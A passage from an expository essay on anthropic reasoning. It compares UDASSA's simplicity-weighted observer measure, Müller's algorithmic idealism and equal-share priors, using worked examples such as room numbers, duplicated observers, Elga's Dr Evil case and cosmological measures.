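| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
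| 10 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 64 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 39 bits | 2^−39 (about 1 in 550 billion) | about 275 billion to 1 | about 1.2 billion to 1 |

Under the first code, the weights of the million rooms add up to 1, to within about one part in a million, so we can read them as probabilities. Everybody in the building should be 50 per cent confident of being in room 1 and more than 99 per cent confident of being in one of the first 127 rooms. If all the rooms were equally likely, the second figure would be about 0.01 per cent.

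Hutter's index of stars instead gave every star a number of the same length. A program can do this for the rooms by first counting them and then reading a twenty-bit number. If the extra instructions take ten bits, every room has a 30-bit address, which is shorter than the 39-bit address of room 1,000,000. Most rooms now have roughly equal weights. But the 30-bit addresses together contribute only about a thousandth of the total, so the first few rooms keep nearly all the probability. Because the universal prior includes both kinds of program, it can assign almost equal weights to most people in a large population even though an observer should strongly expect to be one of the exceptions.

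In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a single extra bit of description can change the probability of heads. The wiki page *UDASSA* considers two ways to describe her three possible awakenings. If all three descriptions have the same length, the probability of heads is 1/3, as under SIA. The descriptions could instead use one bit to specify how the coin landed and, after tails, a second bit to specify the day. Each awakening after tails then has half the weight of the awakening after heads, so the probability of heads is 1/2, as under SSA with a narrow reference class.

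### The case for unequal weights

To predict what you will see, you need to weight the observers you might be. Suppose you know for certain that the world contains Bob, who is about to see red, and Sally, who is about to see blue, and that both have had your experiences so far. You still can't determine how strongly to expect red without weighting Bob and Sally. Solomonoff induction includes such weights, so anyone who uses it to predict what they will see cannot leave them out.

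UDASSA also does not require a whole number of observers, which helps when it is unclear whether a physical system contains one observer or two. It gives usable probabilities even when there are infinitely many observers, because unequal weights can still add up to 1.

*UDASSA*, an encyclopedia entry by King and Ravid with the same title as the wiki page, mentions another advantage. The complexity of any other rule for sampling observers limits UDASSA's error relative to that rule. If a program of k bits can draw observers according to the other rule, UDASSA includes that program in its sum, so it gives every observer at least 2^−k times the probability that the other rule does. The million rooms got their 30-bit addresses this way, with k equal to ten. That example also showed that such a guarantee can leave a probability too low by a factor of a thousand. A reasoner unsure about SSA and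 SIA can also divide her confidence between them without adopting the universal prior.

Finney also thought UDASSA predicts that the laws and initial conditions of our universe fit into a fairly short program. The success of physics supports this, but it also supports every other theory that favours simple worlds. A more distinctive prediction is that we should be surprised to find ourselves running on a very small or very fast computer, unless there are a great many such minds, because they occupy less space or time and so are harder to locate.

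### A computer that splits in two

Christiano says the theory resolved some of his confusion about simulations. The puzzle involves a flat computer, two atoms thick, that simulates a person. If somebody splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both continue the same simulation, does the amount of experience change?

If dividing the thick computer into two thin ones changed anything, the change must have happened at some moment. Perhaps it happened when the layers lost contact, but each layer may have been able to run by itself long before that. We can also imagine two separate computers that periodically compare their states and destroy themselves if they find a difference. It is hard to believe that a comparison that finds no difference removes a person. If the division changed nothing, the thick computer must have counted for as much as the two thin ones together. Some simulations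 then count for more than others that run the same program, and we need a rule for how much more.

UDASSA provides one. Suppose an address of n bits picks out a single layer of atoms that runs the simulation. The thick computer has two layers, so two addresses pick out the same experience, and the measure of that experience is 2 × 2^−n. After the division, two addresses of about the same length pick out the two thin computers. The total measure is the same at every stage, so there is no need to decide when one person became two.

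The argument assumes that addresses point to layers of atoms. If the shortest address picks out a computation instead, thickness may make no difference, and the division may increase the total after all. Even if addresses do point to layers, the result is uncomfortable. Suppose the operator lets a simulated person choose between being moved to a computer half as thick and a coin toss that shuts her down if it lands heads. If she goes by expected measure alone, she should be indifferent, since either option halves it, even though she would never notice the move to a thinner computer.

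One can also deny that the number of people in the computer must change at a definite moment. Many ordinary concepts have vague boundaries, and the number of people in a computer may be vague too. The splitting case is therefore a reason to consider weights that depend on the physical substrate, but it does not require weights based on program length.

### Identical people and a losing bet

The people in the million rooms are equally real, and they have the same brain processes and the same experiences. Yet under UDASSA, a person with those experiences should strongly expect to be behind door number 1, only because the number 1 is short in binary. One critic calls this "soul magnetism", because the weights behave as if some bodies attracted souls more strongly than others.

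Supporters can reply that door numbers are an oversimplified example and that the shortest address would use something else. People have suggested standing next to a large landmark, being unusually tall or living at a time with a short description. Any of these might make a person easier to find, but none seems to be a reason to think that you are that person.

A bet makes the difficulty concrete. An experimenter wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and each time you have no memory of the other awakening. You care only about the awakening you are now having. Under the three-symbol prior, room 1 has three times the weight of room 2, so your confidence that you are in room 1 is 75 per cent. The experimenter offers to pay you $30 if you are in room 1, provided that you pay him $70 if you are in room 2. The expected gain is

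0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5

so you accept. But your reasoning is the same in both rooms, so you accept twice. One awakening wins $30 and the other loses $70, and every repetition of the experiment costs the two of them $40 between them. With equal chances, the bet has an expected loss of $20, and you would turn it down. You would also turn it down under UDASSA if the doors had the numbers 0 and 1, since each of those takes a single digit.

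A supporter can rightly object that the combined loss of $40 is irrelevant, because each awakening cares only about itself. But half of all the awakenings are in room 2, and every one of those loses. To defend 75 per cent as a forecast, the supporter has to count awakenings in room 1 three times as much when adding up the results. This weighting is consistent, so the bet does not refute UDASSA. However, the weighting removes one of the usual reasons for trusting a probability, which is that it matches how often people who rely on it are right.

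### Weights as degrees of care

Some supporters answer that an observer-moment's weight is how much one cares about it, rather than a forecast. On this reading, you accept the bet because $30 in room 1 matters more to you than $70 in room 2, not because you expect to walk out and find that you were in room 1.

Dai came to this kind of position when he gave up UDASSA. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007), he pointed out that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal prior. If measure is an objective feature of reality, one machine must be special, and Dai could not imagine what would make it so. Finney had raised the same worry two years earlier: one machine might make heads more likely than tails and another the reverse, and they cannot both be right. He hoped that one machine would eventually stand out as the natural one, but admitted this was relatively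 unlikely.

Dai also objects that computation is only a small part of mathematics. He illustrated the problem in *is induction unformalizable?* with a story about aliens who sell black boxes. The aliens claim that a box can tell whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do. Human scientists test a sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But the artificial intelligence that protects the Earth from fraud runs on UDASSA, and it forbids the sale. The universal prior gives such a box a probability of zero, and no test could raise that probability. Dai tried a measure based on the length of descriptions in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. He found that it raised the same questions, since one has to choose a version of set theory and some possible structures might still fall outside it.

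Dai's other argument is about decisions. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you, for a total of 91. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you are right. All the copies run the same deterministic program, so they all give the same answer. If each copy counts equally, 91 of every 100 observer-moments like yours follow a 0, so your probability for 0 is 91 per cent. Yet if you answer "not 0", your family gets the money in nine cases out of ten. Dai concludes that a decision should be based on the measure of the outcomes that depend on it, not on the measure of one's own observer-moment.

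UDASSA alone does not imply the 91 per cent figure. If each copy's address needs extra bits to identify the copy, the copies might share the weight of the original, and the probability of 0 would stay near 10 per cent. A person can also accept 91 per cent and still answer "not 0", because the scientist pays the family once per world, not once per copy. So the case shows that a person can choose well here without using the probability, but it does not show that the probability is wrong.

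Dai had already sketched an alternative in a 2001 message, *no need for anthropic reasoning*, in which you decide by asking what would happen if all the instances of you made the same choice. He later developed this into updateless decision theory. An agent that follows the theory chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in response to each possible observation. It picks the policy whose consequences it likes best across all the worlds it considers possible, without first working out which observer it probably is. Dai allows the weights on those consequences to be subjective, because they express how much the agent cares about them.

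If the weights represent how much to care about each observer, they no longer commit anyone to strange expectations, but they are hard to defend morally. Under the first code for the million rooms, the person in room 1 has 4,096 times the weight of the person in room 100. Giving the person in room 1 a sweet would then take priority over saving the arm of the person in room 100, unless the arm matters more than 4,096 times as much as the sweet. Yet losing an arm hurts just as much in room 100 as in room 1. Caring more about people with blond hair would be equally consistent, but few would think consistency a good reason to do so.

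The weights are no easier to accept for someone who cares only about herself. If she doesn't know which room she is in, she has to value her own arm 4,096 times less in the case where she is in room 100, and she may well regret this if she opens the door and finds that she is in that room.

Updateless decision theory lets the agent choose the weights, so she could care equally about people with identical experiences, at least when there are finitely many of them. She would then not need to consider how simply each person can be located when comparing them. Hutter's argument gives her no reason to consider it, because it is about what a theory needs to predict an observer's data, not how much that observer matters.

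## Second view: start from the observer and derive the world

UDASSA assigns weights to observer-moments, but its supporters usually explain those weights by programs that compute a world and then locate an observer in it. In *Law without law* (2019), Markus Müller, a quantum physicist in Vienna, starts with the observer's data alone. He thinks the observer's standpoint is the right place to begin and doesn't need correcting. He assumes no external world and tries to derive why there appears to be one.

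Müller (2026) starts from the observer partly because a complete description of the world may not tell a person what to expect. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, he imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan the patient's body after death and run the scan in a simulated world. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor answers that there is a human being now and a computer running a simulation later, and that there are no further facts to know. Asking the simulated person would not help, because the answer would be yes in any case. Müller thinks a theory should give the patient some guidance. He also wants to explain why there is a world with laws at all, so he cannot start by assuming one.

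### Observer states and their chances

An observer state is a finite string of bits that records everything an observer has access to at one moment, including current observations and conscious and unconscious memories. Müller suggests thinking of it roughly as a dump of all the information in a brain. He counts every finite string as an observer state, although nearly all of them have nothing to do with people or animals. His theory contains only these states and the chances of moving from one to another, and does not treat observers as additional objects with locations.

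If the present state is x, the next state is x with one more bit at the end. The chance that this bit is a is

P(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where M is the universal prior. The denominator leaves out programs that print x and then nothing more, so the chances of a 0 and a 1 add up to 1.

This is the formula for Solomonoff induction with a new meaning. Ordinarily, a reasoner uses it to predict bits that come from some unknown source. Müller instead treats the formula as the basic law of what happens, with no source behind the bits. The chances it gives do not depend on anybody's beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall next, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

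Müller argues for the formula by extrapolating from science. If a computer could in principle calculate the probability of each outcome of any physical experiment, Solomonoff induction would converge on the predictions of the correct physics, given enough data. Müller proposes that induction also gives the right answer in cases that physics was not designed for, such as the patient's.

### Why there appears to be a world

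The main theorem concerns computable laws, where a law μ is any rule that gives probabilities for the observer's next bit on the basis of the earlier ones. It assumes that the observer's string grows forever and never loses a bit. For every computable μ, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n grows, for b = 0 and b = 1

The proof combines two facts from Solomonoff induction. When the bits come from μ, the prior's predictions converge to μ's with probability 1. The prior also assigns every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its probability under μ, so it assigns the sequences on which its predictions converge to μ's a total probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). In Müller's theory, the prior sets the observer's actual chance of getting each sequence. For a law of 10 bits, she therefore has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a sequence on which the chances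 of her next observations converge to those given by the law.

Some early bits may, by luck, look like the typical output of a simple law. Programs that follow the law then gain weight relative to the others, which makes the next bits more likely to follow it too. If an observer's string so far consists of n ones, the chance that the next bit is a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most values of n, this is on the order of 1/n.

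To get from a law to a world, Müller considers the shortest program that generates the observer's bits according to μ, using random bits as it runs. The program's working memory contains much more than its output. An observer who wants to predict her future does well to model the whole computation, which Müller identifies with what she calls the external world. For example, if a brick is falling towards her foot, the part of the computation that corresponds to the brick is a good guide to whether she will soon feel pain. The computation starts in a simple state, because its program is short, and becomes more complex as it runs, so an observer who traces it backwards will arrive at something like a Big Bang.

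Simple laws can produce complex experiences, just as a fair coin has a short description but a long run of its tosses does not. Müller says readers often misunderstand this and object that our experiences are far too complex for his theory.

The theorem is weaker than Müller's claim that observers will see a world of this kind with high probability. It gives each law a minimum probability, and if known physics takes 16,000 bits to describe, as Hutter guessed, its minimum is at most 2^−16,000. The theorem sets no upper limit on the combined probability of the complicated laws. Müller also says he does not know whether an observer's chances are certain to converge on some computable law, but he assumes in the rest of the paper that they do.

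### Sharing a world with other people

If each observer's chances depend only on her own state, two people who meet might not share a world in any real sense. Müller imagines that Alice lives in an apparent world of the kind just described and sees Bob in it. In her world, Bob's brain contains a string of bits, and the law of that world gives probabilities for how the string will change. But the string is also an observer state, so the universal prior gives the chances of what comes next from Bob's own point of view. Alice may be nearly certain that she will see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, but it doesn't follow immediately that Bob is likely to see a sunrise.

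A second theorem gives conditions under which Bob's first-person chances approach the ones that Alice would calculate for him. There must be a computable rule for reading Bob's state off Alice's world, and the string it produces must grow forever without losing or changing any earlier bits. The probabilities that Alice's world gives for Bob then form a computable law, so Solomonoff's convergence result applies. The two sets of chances converge as Bob's string gets longer, with probability 1 according to Alice's world.

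Solomonoff's error bound indicates how quickly this happens. Suppose the laws of Alice's world and the rule for finding Bob together take 20,000 bits. The expected sum of the squared differences between the two sets of chances, over Bob's whole history, is then at most about 7,000, plus a constant. If Bob's state contains billions of bits, the two sets must agree closely at nearly every step.

They can disagree when Bob's state is simple. If his string can be described in 500 bits, a slightly longer program can print the string and continue it in some arbitrary way. That program has far more weight than the 20,000-bit law of Alice's world, so what Alice sees happen to Bob is a poor guide to what happens from his point of view. Müller supports this with an informal argument and describes the exact condition as a reasonable conjecture. He first called such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie", which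 is misleading because he does not mean that anybody lacks consciousness, and has since changed the name to "probabilistic changeling".

The two descriptions also differ if a meteorite kills Bob in Alice's world. His string in her world ends, but the postulates give every state a successor, so from his own point of view he goes on to some other experience. Müller declines to say what it would be, because dying probably involves a great loss of memory and his theory cannot yet represent forgetting.

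### What happens to a simulated person

Suppose a computer simulates Alice, who is content now, and the program is about to make her suffer. Müller thinks the ethics of running it depend on whether the simulation is closed or open.

A closed simulation takes no input from outside except random bits. At first Alice's state is so simple that she is a probabilistic zombie, and the suffering on the screen has little bearing on what she will experience. Later her first-person chances converge on the program's, and she will probably suffer. But Müller denies that the operators cause this. Alice's chances depend on the program's length and how well it fits her state, and both would be the same if nobody had ever run it. He compares the operators to people watching a documentary about a war, who do not harm the soldiers in it. For the same reason, he thinks switching off a closed simulation does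 not kill anyone.

In an open simulation, the operators talk to Alice or intervene in her surroundings. Her state gradually accumulates traces of the outside world, so the best short program for her experiences has to include the operators. Müller concludes that their choices do affect her, and that torturing her would be a real crime.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his postulates, under which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. An example in *Algorithmic Idealism* shows why. Somebody watching a simulated woman called Charlie suddenly puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The Charlie on the screen will be astonished. But the intervention didn't alter her state, so her first-person chances are unchanged, and from her own point of view the rabbit will probably never appear. By the same reasoning, a sudden act of cruelty would probably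 not reach her either. The operators seem to affect what she experiences only through regular interventions that her state already reflects.

Müller treats the operators' choices as free for practical purposes, and points out that no physical theory has free will built into its equations. That is fair, but in his theory, unlike in ordinary physics, a change in a person's surroundings cannot alter her future if her brain is the same at the moment of the change.

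Müller tentatively advises the dying patient to be hopeful. The patient may experience the simulated world if its program is simple, though a paradise tailored to one person's wishes would probably be too complicated. The patient may not have needed to pay the company, because the simulated world exists mathematically whether or not anyone runs it.

### Algorithmic idealism

Müller now presents the theory as one version of a broader framework called algorithmic idealism, which has two postulates. The first is that everything that can be said about an agent at a given moment, including what can be inferred about its past and future, depends on its "self state", his new name for an observer state. The second is that some universal method of induction determines an objective likelihood for each next state. This likelihood expresses what you should believe will happen to you next if you knew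 your own state.

The 2019 theory, which he now calls the bit model, implements this framework using strings of bits and Solomonoff induction. He regards it as preliminary because its states never lose information, whereas people forget. He is looking for a model that allows forgetting but keeps versions of the theorems, and has not found one.

Despite its name, algorithmic idealism does not make consciousness fundamental. Müller also rejects the charge of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. He calls the theory "maximally non-solipsistic" because, he argues, all self states exist as mathematical patterns, which suggests that all possible minds exist in some sense.

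Christiano, by contrast, has said that his own approach is "defined by" solipsism. His method is close to Müller's, since he also applies the simplicity prior to a person's subjective state. Whether the label fits either approach depends on what "solipsism" means. Neither has to deny that other people have experiences, but both explain a person's expectations without first assuming a world that she shares with others. Müller needs an additional theorem to recover that world, and the theorem holds only under the conditions described above.

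### Does this answer the problem of privilege?

Müller's derivation accepts Cartesian privilege. μ is a law for one observer's bits, so its length includes that of a bridge rule. Müller acknowledges this in a note, saying that both the world and the observer's place in it have to be simple.

In the example of the towel over the camera, the rival theory says that a constant of nature changes when every pixel goes black. Like ordinary physics, it is a computable law for the observer's bits, and with the earlier bit counts it has about a billionth of the weight of ordinary physics until the pixels go black. Kosoy objected that an agent who takes the rival theory seriously is reasoning badly about physics. Müller can reply that no independent physical world exists for the agent to be wrong about. His postulates commit him to a small but real chance that the constant will change when the towel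 covers the camera.

The run of ones has the same feature. A 0 is far more likely after 2^1000 ones than after most runs of similar length, because 2^1000 has a short description. On this view, the laws of nature are most likely to fail at moments that are simple to specify from the observer's standpoint. Müller says that if the theory predicted large fluctuations in the laws and we did not see them, the theory would be ruled out. However, an exception with a chance of one in a billion would be very hard to detect.

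Unequal observer weights also return as unequal chances of what an observer will experience next. Anna and Ben have had the same experiences so far, so they share a single observer state, and for Müller it makes no sense for either to ask which of the two they are. But if Anna is about to see red and Ben is about to see blue, the bridge rules from the earlier example give an 8/9 chance of seeing red next. Müller uses similar reasoning to argue that you should not expect to have the experiences of a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by random fluctuation, however many such brains there are.

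### Objective chances without definite values

The 8/9 in this example depends on the universal machine, and this kind of dependence helped turn Dai against UDASSA. Müller accepts that no machine is special and postulates that only results that hold for every universal machine count as predictions of his theory. He concedes that the choice of machine can give the next bit almost any probability between 0 and 1. His theory therefore doesn't determine whether Anna's future or Ben's is more likely.

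Müller defends this with an imaginary conversation. A physicist who knows only Newton's mechanics complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities, when a proper theory would predict what will happen. The quantum physicist replies that nature determines only the probabilities. The quantum physicist then makes the same complaint to a third physicist, whose theory gives an infinite set of probability distributions. Müller argues that nature may not contain enough structure to fix the probabilities either. The set still limits what to expect, because every distribution in it gives a high probability that a computable regularity will continue once it has held for long enough. Anyone who uses the theory must also choose one machine and keep to it, so they cannot adjust the probabilities as they go.

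Another advantage of using the whole set is that it doesn't matter which observations one writes as 0 and which as 1. Müller proves that any computable relabelling that preserves the order of the bits gives the same set of distributions.

The analogy with quantum theory fails when it comes to testing. A thousand photons provide a good test of the claim that a photon has a 50 per cent chance of passing through a mirror. But for any finite record of observations, some universal machine makes that record probable, so no finite record contradicts every machine. The firm predictions of Müller's theory concern the long run, whereas the patient wants to know about a single step from a single state. Müller's postulate also gives no standard for which machines are reasonable, so it cannot support the reply that a brain contains enough data for all reasonable machines to agree about what comes next.

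### Predictions that only one person can check

Only the patient could find out whether they wake up in the simulation, and Müller accepts that many of his most striking predictions are private in this way. He replies that his theory also makes public predictions, such as that observers will find simple probabilistic laws. If the public predictions are correct, they give us a reason to trust the private ones. Physicists reason similarly when they use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole, although nobody who went in could report back.

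The argument is sound in principle, but public success favours a theory only over rivals that lack the same success. Someone who believes in an external world with simple, computable laws expects the same orderly observations. Müller can say that he derives the simple laws while ordinary physics assumes them, but Hutter also derives a preference for simple laws from the universal prior while keeping the external world.

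Private evidence may be inconclusive even for the person who has it. Suppose the patient's death is final and the simulation creates a new person with the patient's memories. That person would also remember the hospital and feel that the procedure had worked. Müller mentions death as another private test, but adds that you might forget what you were testing in the process.

Public evidence that favoured Müller's theory over its rivals would be more useful, and he hopes to find it in quantum physics. Measurements on pairs of distant particles can show correlations stronger than any local classical mechanism can produce, breaking a limit known as a Bell inequality. In Müller's example, an observer runs such an experiment in a classical world, but on some runs she returns to her exact earlier state and forgets that the run took place. The runs she remembers are a biased sample, and their correlations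 break the limit. The example assumes the kind of forgetting that his model does not yet allow. In the 2019 text, Müller claims that the theory predicts these correlations, but in the abstract published in the journal *Quantum* in 2020, he says only that they "might be understood as consequences" of it. The example also produces stronger correlations than quantum physics allows. On the usual scale, classical correlations reach at most 2 and quantum ones about 2.83, but the forgetful observer sees 4.

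## Third view: prefer simple worlds and treat their observers equally

Under UDASSA, you can be more likely to be one person than another with the same experiences because the first has a smaller number on their door. Müller's theory does not settle whether this happens, because the answer depends on the choice of universal machine. A third approach uses simplicity only to compare worlds, then divides each world's probability equally among the people in it who might be you. The philosophers and physicists who defend versions of this approach do not usually measure simplicity in bits, but it is easy to state using the weights of the universal prior.

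### The two-step prior

Let K(w) be the description complexity of a world w, with no observer's standpoint built in. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w who have exactly your evidence. For each of those observers, the two-step prior gives

P(I am this observer in w) ∝ 2^(−K(w)) × 1/n(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Worlds in which nobody has your evidence drop out.

Anna and Ben live in the same world, so K(w) is the same for both, and each should be 50 per cent confident of being Anna. It no longer matters that her bridge rule takes 200 bits and his takes 203. A different universal machine may change the ranking of worlds, but it cannot favour Anna over Ben. In the building with a million rooms, everybody has a one in a million chance of being in room 1.

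Simplicity still matters when the worlds differ. Suppose one world takes 1,000 bits to describe and contains only Anna, while another takes 1,003 bits and contains Anna and Ben. The simpler world has eight times the weight. Someone with their experiences therefore has an 8/9 chance of being Anna in the simpler world, a 1/18 chance of being Anna in the other world, and a 1/18 chance of being Ben.

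The two-step prior also handles the towel over the camera, as long as a fixed rule determines which physical systems have which experiences. But someone has to supply that rule, and the prior includes no penalty for the rule's complexity.

### Elga's argument for equal shares

The best-known argument for the second step comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message. His enemies have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga thinks Dr Evil should consider himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender.

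Elga's principle applies only to people in the same possible world whose situations feel the same from the inside. It does not require you to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat in some other possible world as to be the person you take yourself to be, so it is compatible with preferring simple worlds.

To defend the principle, Elga describes a man called Al, who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. They will duplicate him however it lands, and both men will wake with the same memories. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

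- His probability for heads should be 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
- It should stay at 10 per cent if he finds out that he is Al, because the duplication did not depend on the coin.
- It should also stay at 10 per cent if he finds out that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

By the last two claims, "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are each nine times as probable as "Al and heads", so they are equally probable. Tails has a total probability of 90 per cent, so each gets 45 per cent. "Al and heads" then gets 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "duplicate and heads". Al should therefore be 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

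The last claim is the controversial one, and Elga supports it by changing the experiment. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake only Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Whoever wakes knows he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Somebody would have woken with these memories either way, so Elga thinks waking is no evidence about the coin.

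We can check what this assumes. Let p be the probability of being Al when both men are awake. If the coin is independent of who one is, the probability of heads for the man who wakes is

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

This equals 10 per cent only if p is 1/2. If Al were three bits easier to locate than his duplicate, UDASSA would make p 8/9, and the man who wakes should be about 47 per cent confident of heads. That seems far too high for a coin he knows had a 10 per cent chance of heads.

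The same formula shows why a critic might call the argument circular. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that Elga's treatment of the coma case is justified only if equal shares are assumed from the start. A supporter of UDASSA can say that waking is evidence about the coin, because the man who is easier to find is the one who wakes if it lands heads. The argument should still persuade someone who is more sure that the coin keeps its 10 per cent chance than she is of how to weigh identical people.

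Giving observers equal shares of probability has uncomfortable consequences too. Elga notes that Dr Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and will suffer if they surrender. His enemies could respond by creating thousands of brains of their own. And if more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people in our world have your present experiences, you should conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines views that avoid this conclusion by favouring some observers over others, and finds that such bias leads to puzzles about trusting known chances.

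### Ignorance without a number

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) replies that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces a risk, because she has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Someone who wonders whether there will be a nuclear attack this century faces uncertainty, because her evidence does not support any particular probability. Weatherson thinks Al's ignorance about who he is resembles the nuclear case.

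He represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities. Al could assign the range 0.2 to 0.8 to both "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate", which treats the two possibilities alike without giving either a probability of 1/2.

In the coma case, Weatherson thinks the uncertainty about who Al is spreads to the coin. He compares this to a horse race with six runners. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her probability that the die landed on 2 was exactly 1/6, but it is now as vague as her probability that horse 2 won. If Al's probability of being Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula above gives a range for heads from about 3 to 31 per cent.

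This is a good reply to the claim that Al must give exactly 1/2, but it does not help UDASSA. Weatherson keeps the symmetry between identical people, so, like Elga, he has no reason to adopt a rule that favours Anna. His alternative is also less useful for making decisions, because a range from 0 to 1 wouldn't tell Dr Evil whether to surrender.

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) rejects Elga's argument but defends equal shares on other grounds. It argues that if a theory is correct, people who use equal shares will maximise the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. If 999 of the 1,000 people with your experiences are about to see red, and all 1,000 expect red, 999 of them will be right. As with the bet on room numbers, a supporter of unequal weights can refuse to count every success equally.

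Another difficulty is deciding what should get equal probability. *Against Self-Location* (2024) uses Bertrand's paradox to deny that indifference is a basic principle of rationality, and concludes that some reasoning about multiverses and simulations may rest on weak foundations. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if one spreads probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, 1/3 if over its endpoints, and 1/4 if over its midpoint. A similar choice arises with identical people, although they seem easier to count than chords. If Anna's experience lasts two seconds and Ben's lasts one, Anna gets 1/2 if we count people and 2/3 if we count time.

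### Learning from an experiment in a large world

Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning in 2006. Evidence is non-indexical if one can state it without words like "I" and "now". Neal's reasoner conditions on the fact that somebody has her memories and perceptions in every detail, so she doesn't need a reference class.

This ranks worlds exactly as the two-step prior does, because each world keeps its full weight if at least one person in it has your evidence. It doesn't specify how likely you are to be each of those people. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, considers dividing each world's weight equally among them, which gives the complete two-step prior.

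Both methods have problems when the universe is very large. In an example from *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016), two equally simple theories give different values for a constant of nature. According to theory A, 1 in 20 of the people who measure the constant will get 34.31, and according to theory B, 1 in 1,000 will. You measure it and get 34.31, which ought to favour A by 50 to 1.

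Suppose that a given observer has a chance q of sharing all your evidence, including this result, and that there are N observers. The probability that somebody has your evidence is then

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each observer has probability q of making your measurement, where q is 5 × 10^−29 under A and 10^−30 under B. With N = 10^20 observers, the probability that at least one of them makes it is roughly Nq, which is 50 times higher under A, as it should be. With 10^40 observers, that probability is practically 1 under both theories, so you can't use your measurement to tell which is true.

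In a large enough universe, some Boltzmann brain will seem to remember any given result. Bostrom calls this the freak-observer problem. According to Dorr and Arntzenius, Neal responds by ignoring the possibility that the universe is large enough to contain duplicates of us, and they consider ignoring it plainly unreasonable.

Bostrom solves this by using SSA with a wider reference class, which includes people whose evidence differs from yours. If N(w) is the size of the class in world w, each world keeps a fraction n(w)/N(w) of its weight. In the example, this restores the factor of 50. But you have to decide who belongs in the class, and Tomasik reports that Bostrom thinks the choice may always be partly subjective.

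Azhar and colleagues keep the narrow class and instead multiply each world's weight by n(w), as SIA does. This also restores the factor of 50, but it favours worlds with more people like you even before you do any experiment.

| Rule | Weight of a world in which someone has your evidence | Odds for A with 10^20 observers | Odds for A with 10^40 observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step prior, Neal | 2^(−K(w)) | 50 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
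| Bostrom, with all observers in the class | 2^(−K(w)) × n(w)/N(w) | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Azhar and colleagues | 2^(−K(w)) × n(w) | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

### Making the shares part of the theory

The physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle do not fix the shares in advance. They combine a theory T about the universe with a "xerographic distribution" ξ, which assigns a probability to being each of the copies of us that the universe may contain. The pair gives definite predictions for what we will see:

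P(data | T, ξ) = Σ ξᵢ × P(copy i gets this data | T)

A scientist can then test a theory T and a distribution over its observers together by ordinary Bayesian methods. Suppose T predicts that two of three copies will see red and the other will see blue. A distribution that weights the copies equally gives red a probability of 2/3, while one that puts all the weight on the copy that sees blue gives red a probability of zero. If you see red, you can reject the second distribution.

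Equal shares are then one hypothesis among many, as are UDASSA's unequal weights. Azhar and colleagues object that without an assumption of typicality, observation could hardly rule out any theory. Whatever you see, you can keep your theory by choosing a distribution that makes you likely to be one of the observers who see it. One can answer that such a distribution was improbable to begin with, but that requires a prior over distributions.

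It is also unclear what the test would discover. If Anna sees red and Ben sees blue, each has data that favour a distribution leaning towards themselves, so they have different evidence about ξ even though they live in the same world. Dorr and Arntzenius make a similar objection to the search by cosmologists for the probability measure that nature "subscribes to", since they see no reason to add such a measure to the facts about fields and spacetime. If the phrase merely means the simple measure that best fits one's own data, some Boltzmann brain with different data could correctly name a different measure.

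### Simple rules for dividing a world

Dorr and Arntzenius treat the shares as part of a reasonable prior rather than a further fact about the world. For a finite population, they propose that your prior probability of having some property should equal the expected share of all observers' time that belongs to observers with that property. This divides probability equally over a wide reference class, with time as the unit. They think the prior over worlds should favour simple ones, but they don't give a formula for it.

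Equal shares fail for an infinite population, because each share would have to be zero, and zeros do not add up to 1. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless road with a wall across it. West of the wall the houses are 100 metres apart, and east of it they are 10 kilometres apart. If we take longer and longer stretches of road centred on the wall, the share of houses to the west is always close to 100/101. If we add one house on each side at a time, the share is 1/2. Both methods are fairly simple, so they suggest a compromise. Writing μᵢ for the probabilities that each method gives, and aᵢ for its weight,

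P(I am F | w) = Σ aᵢ × μᵢ(F)

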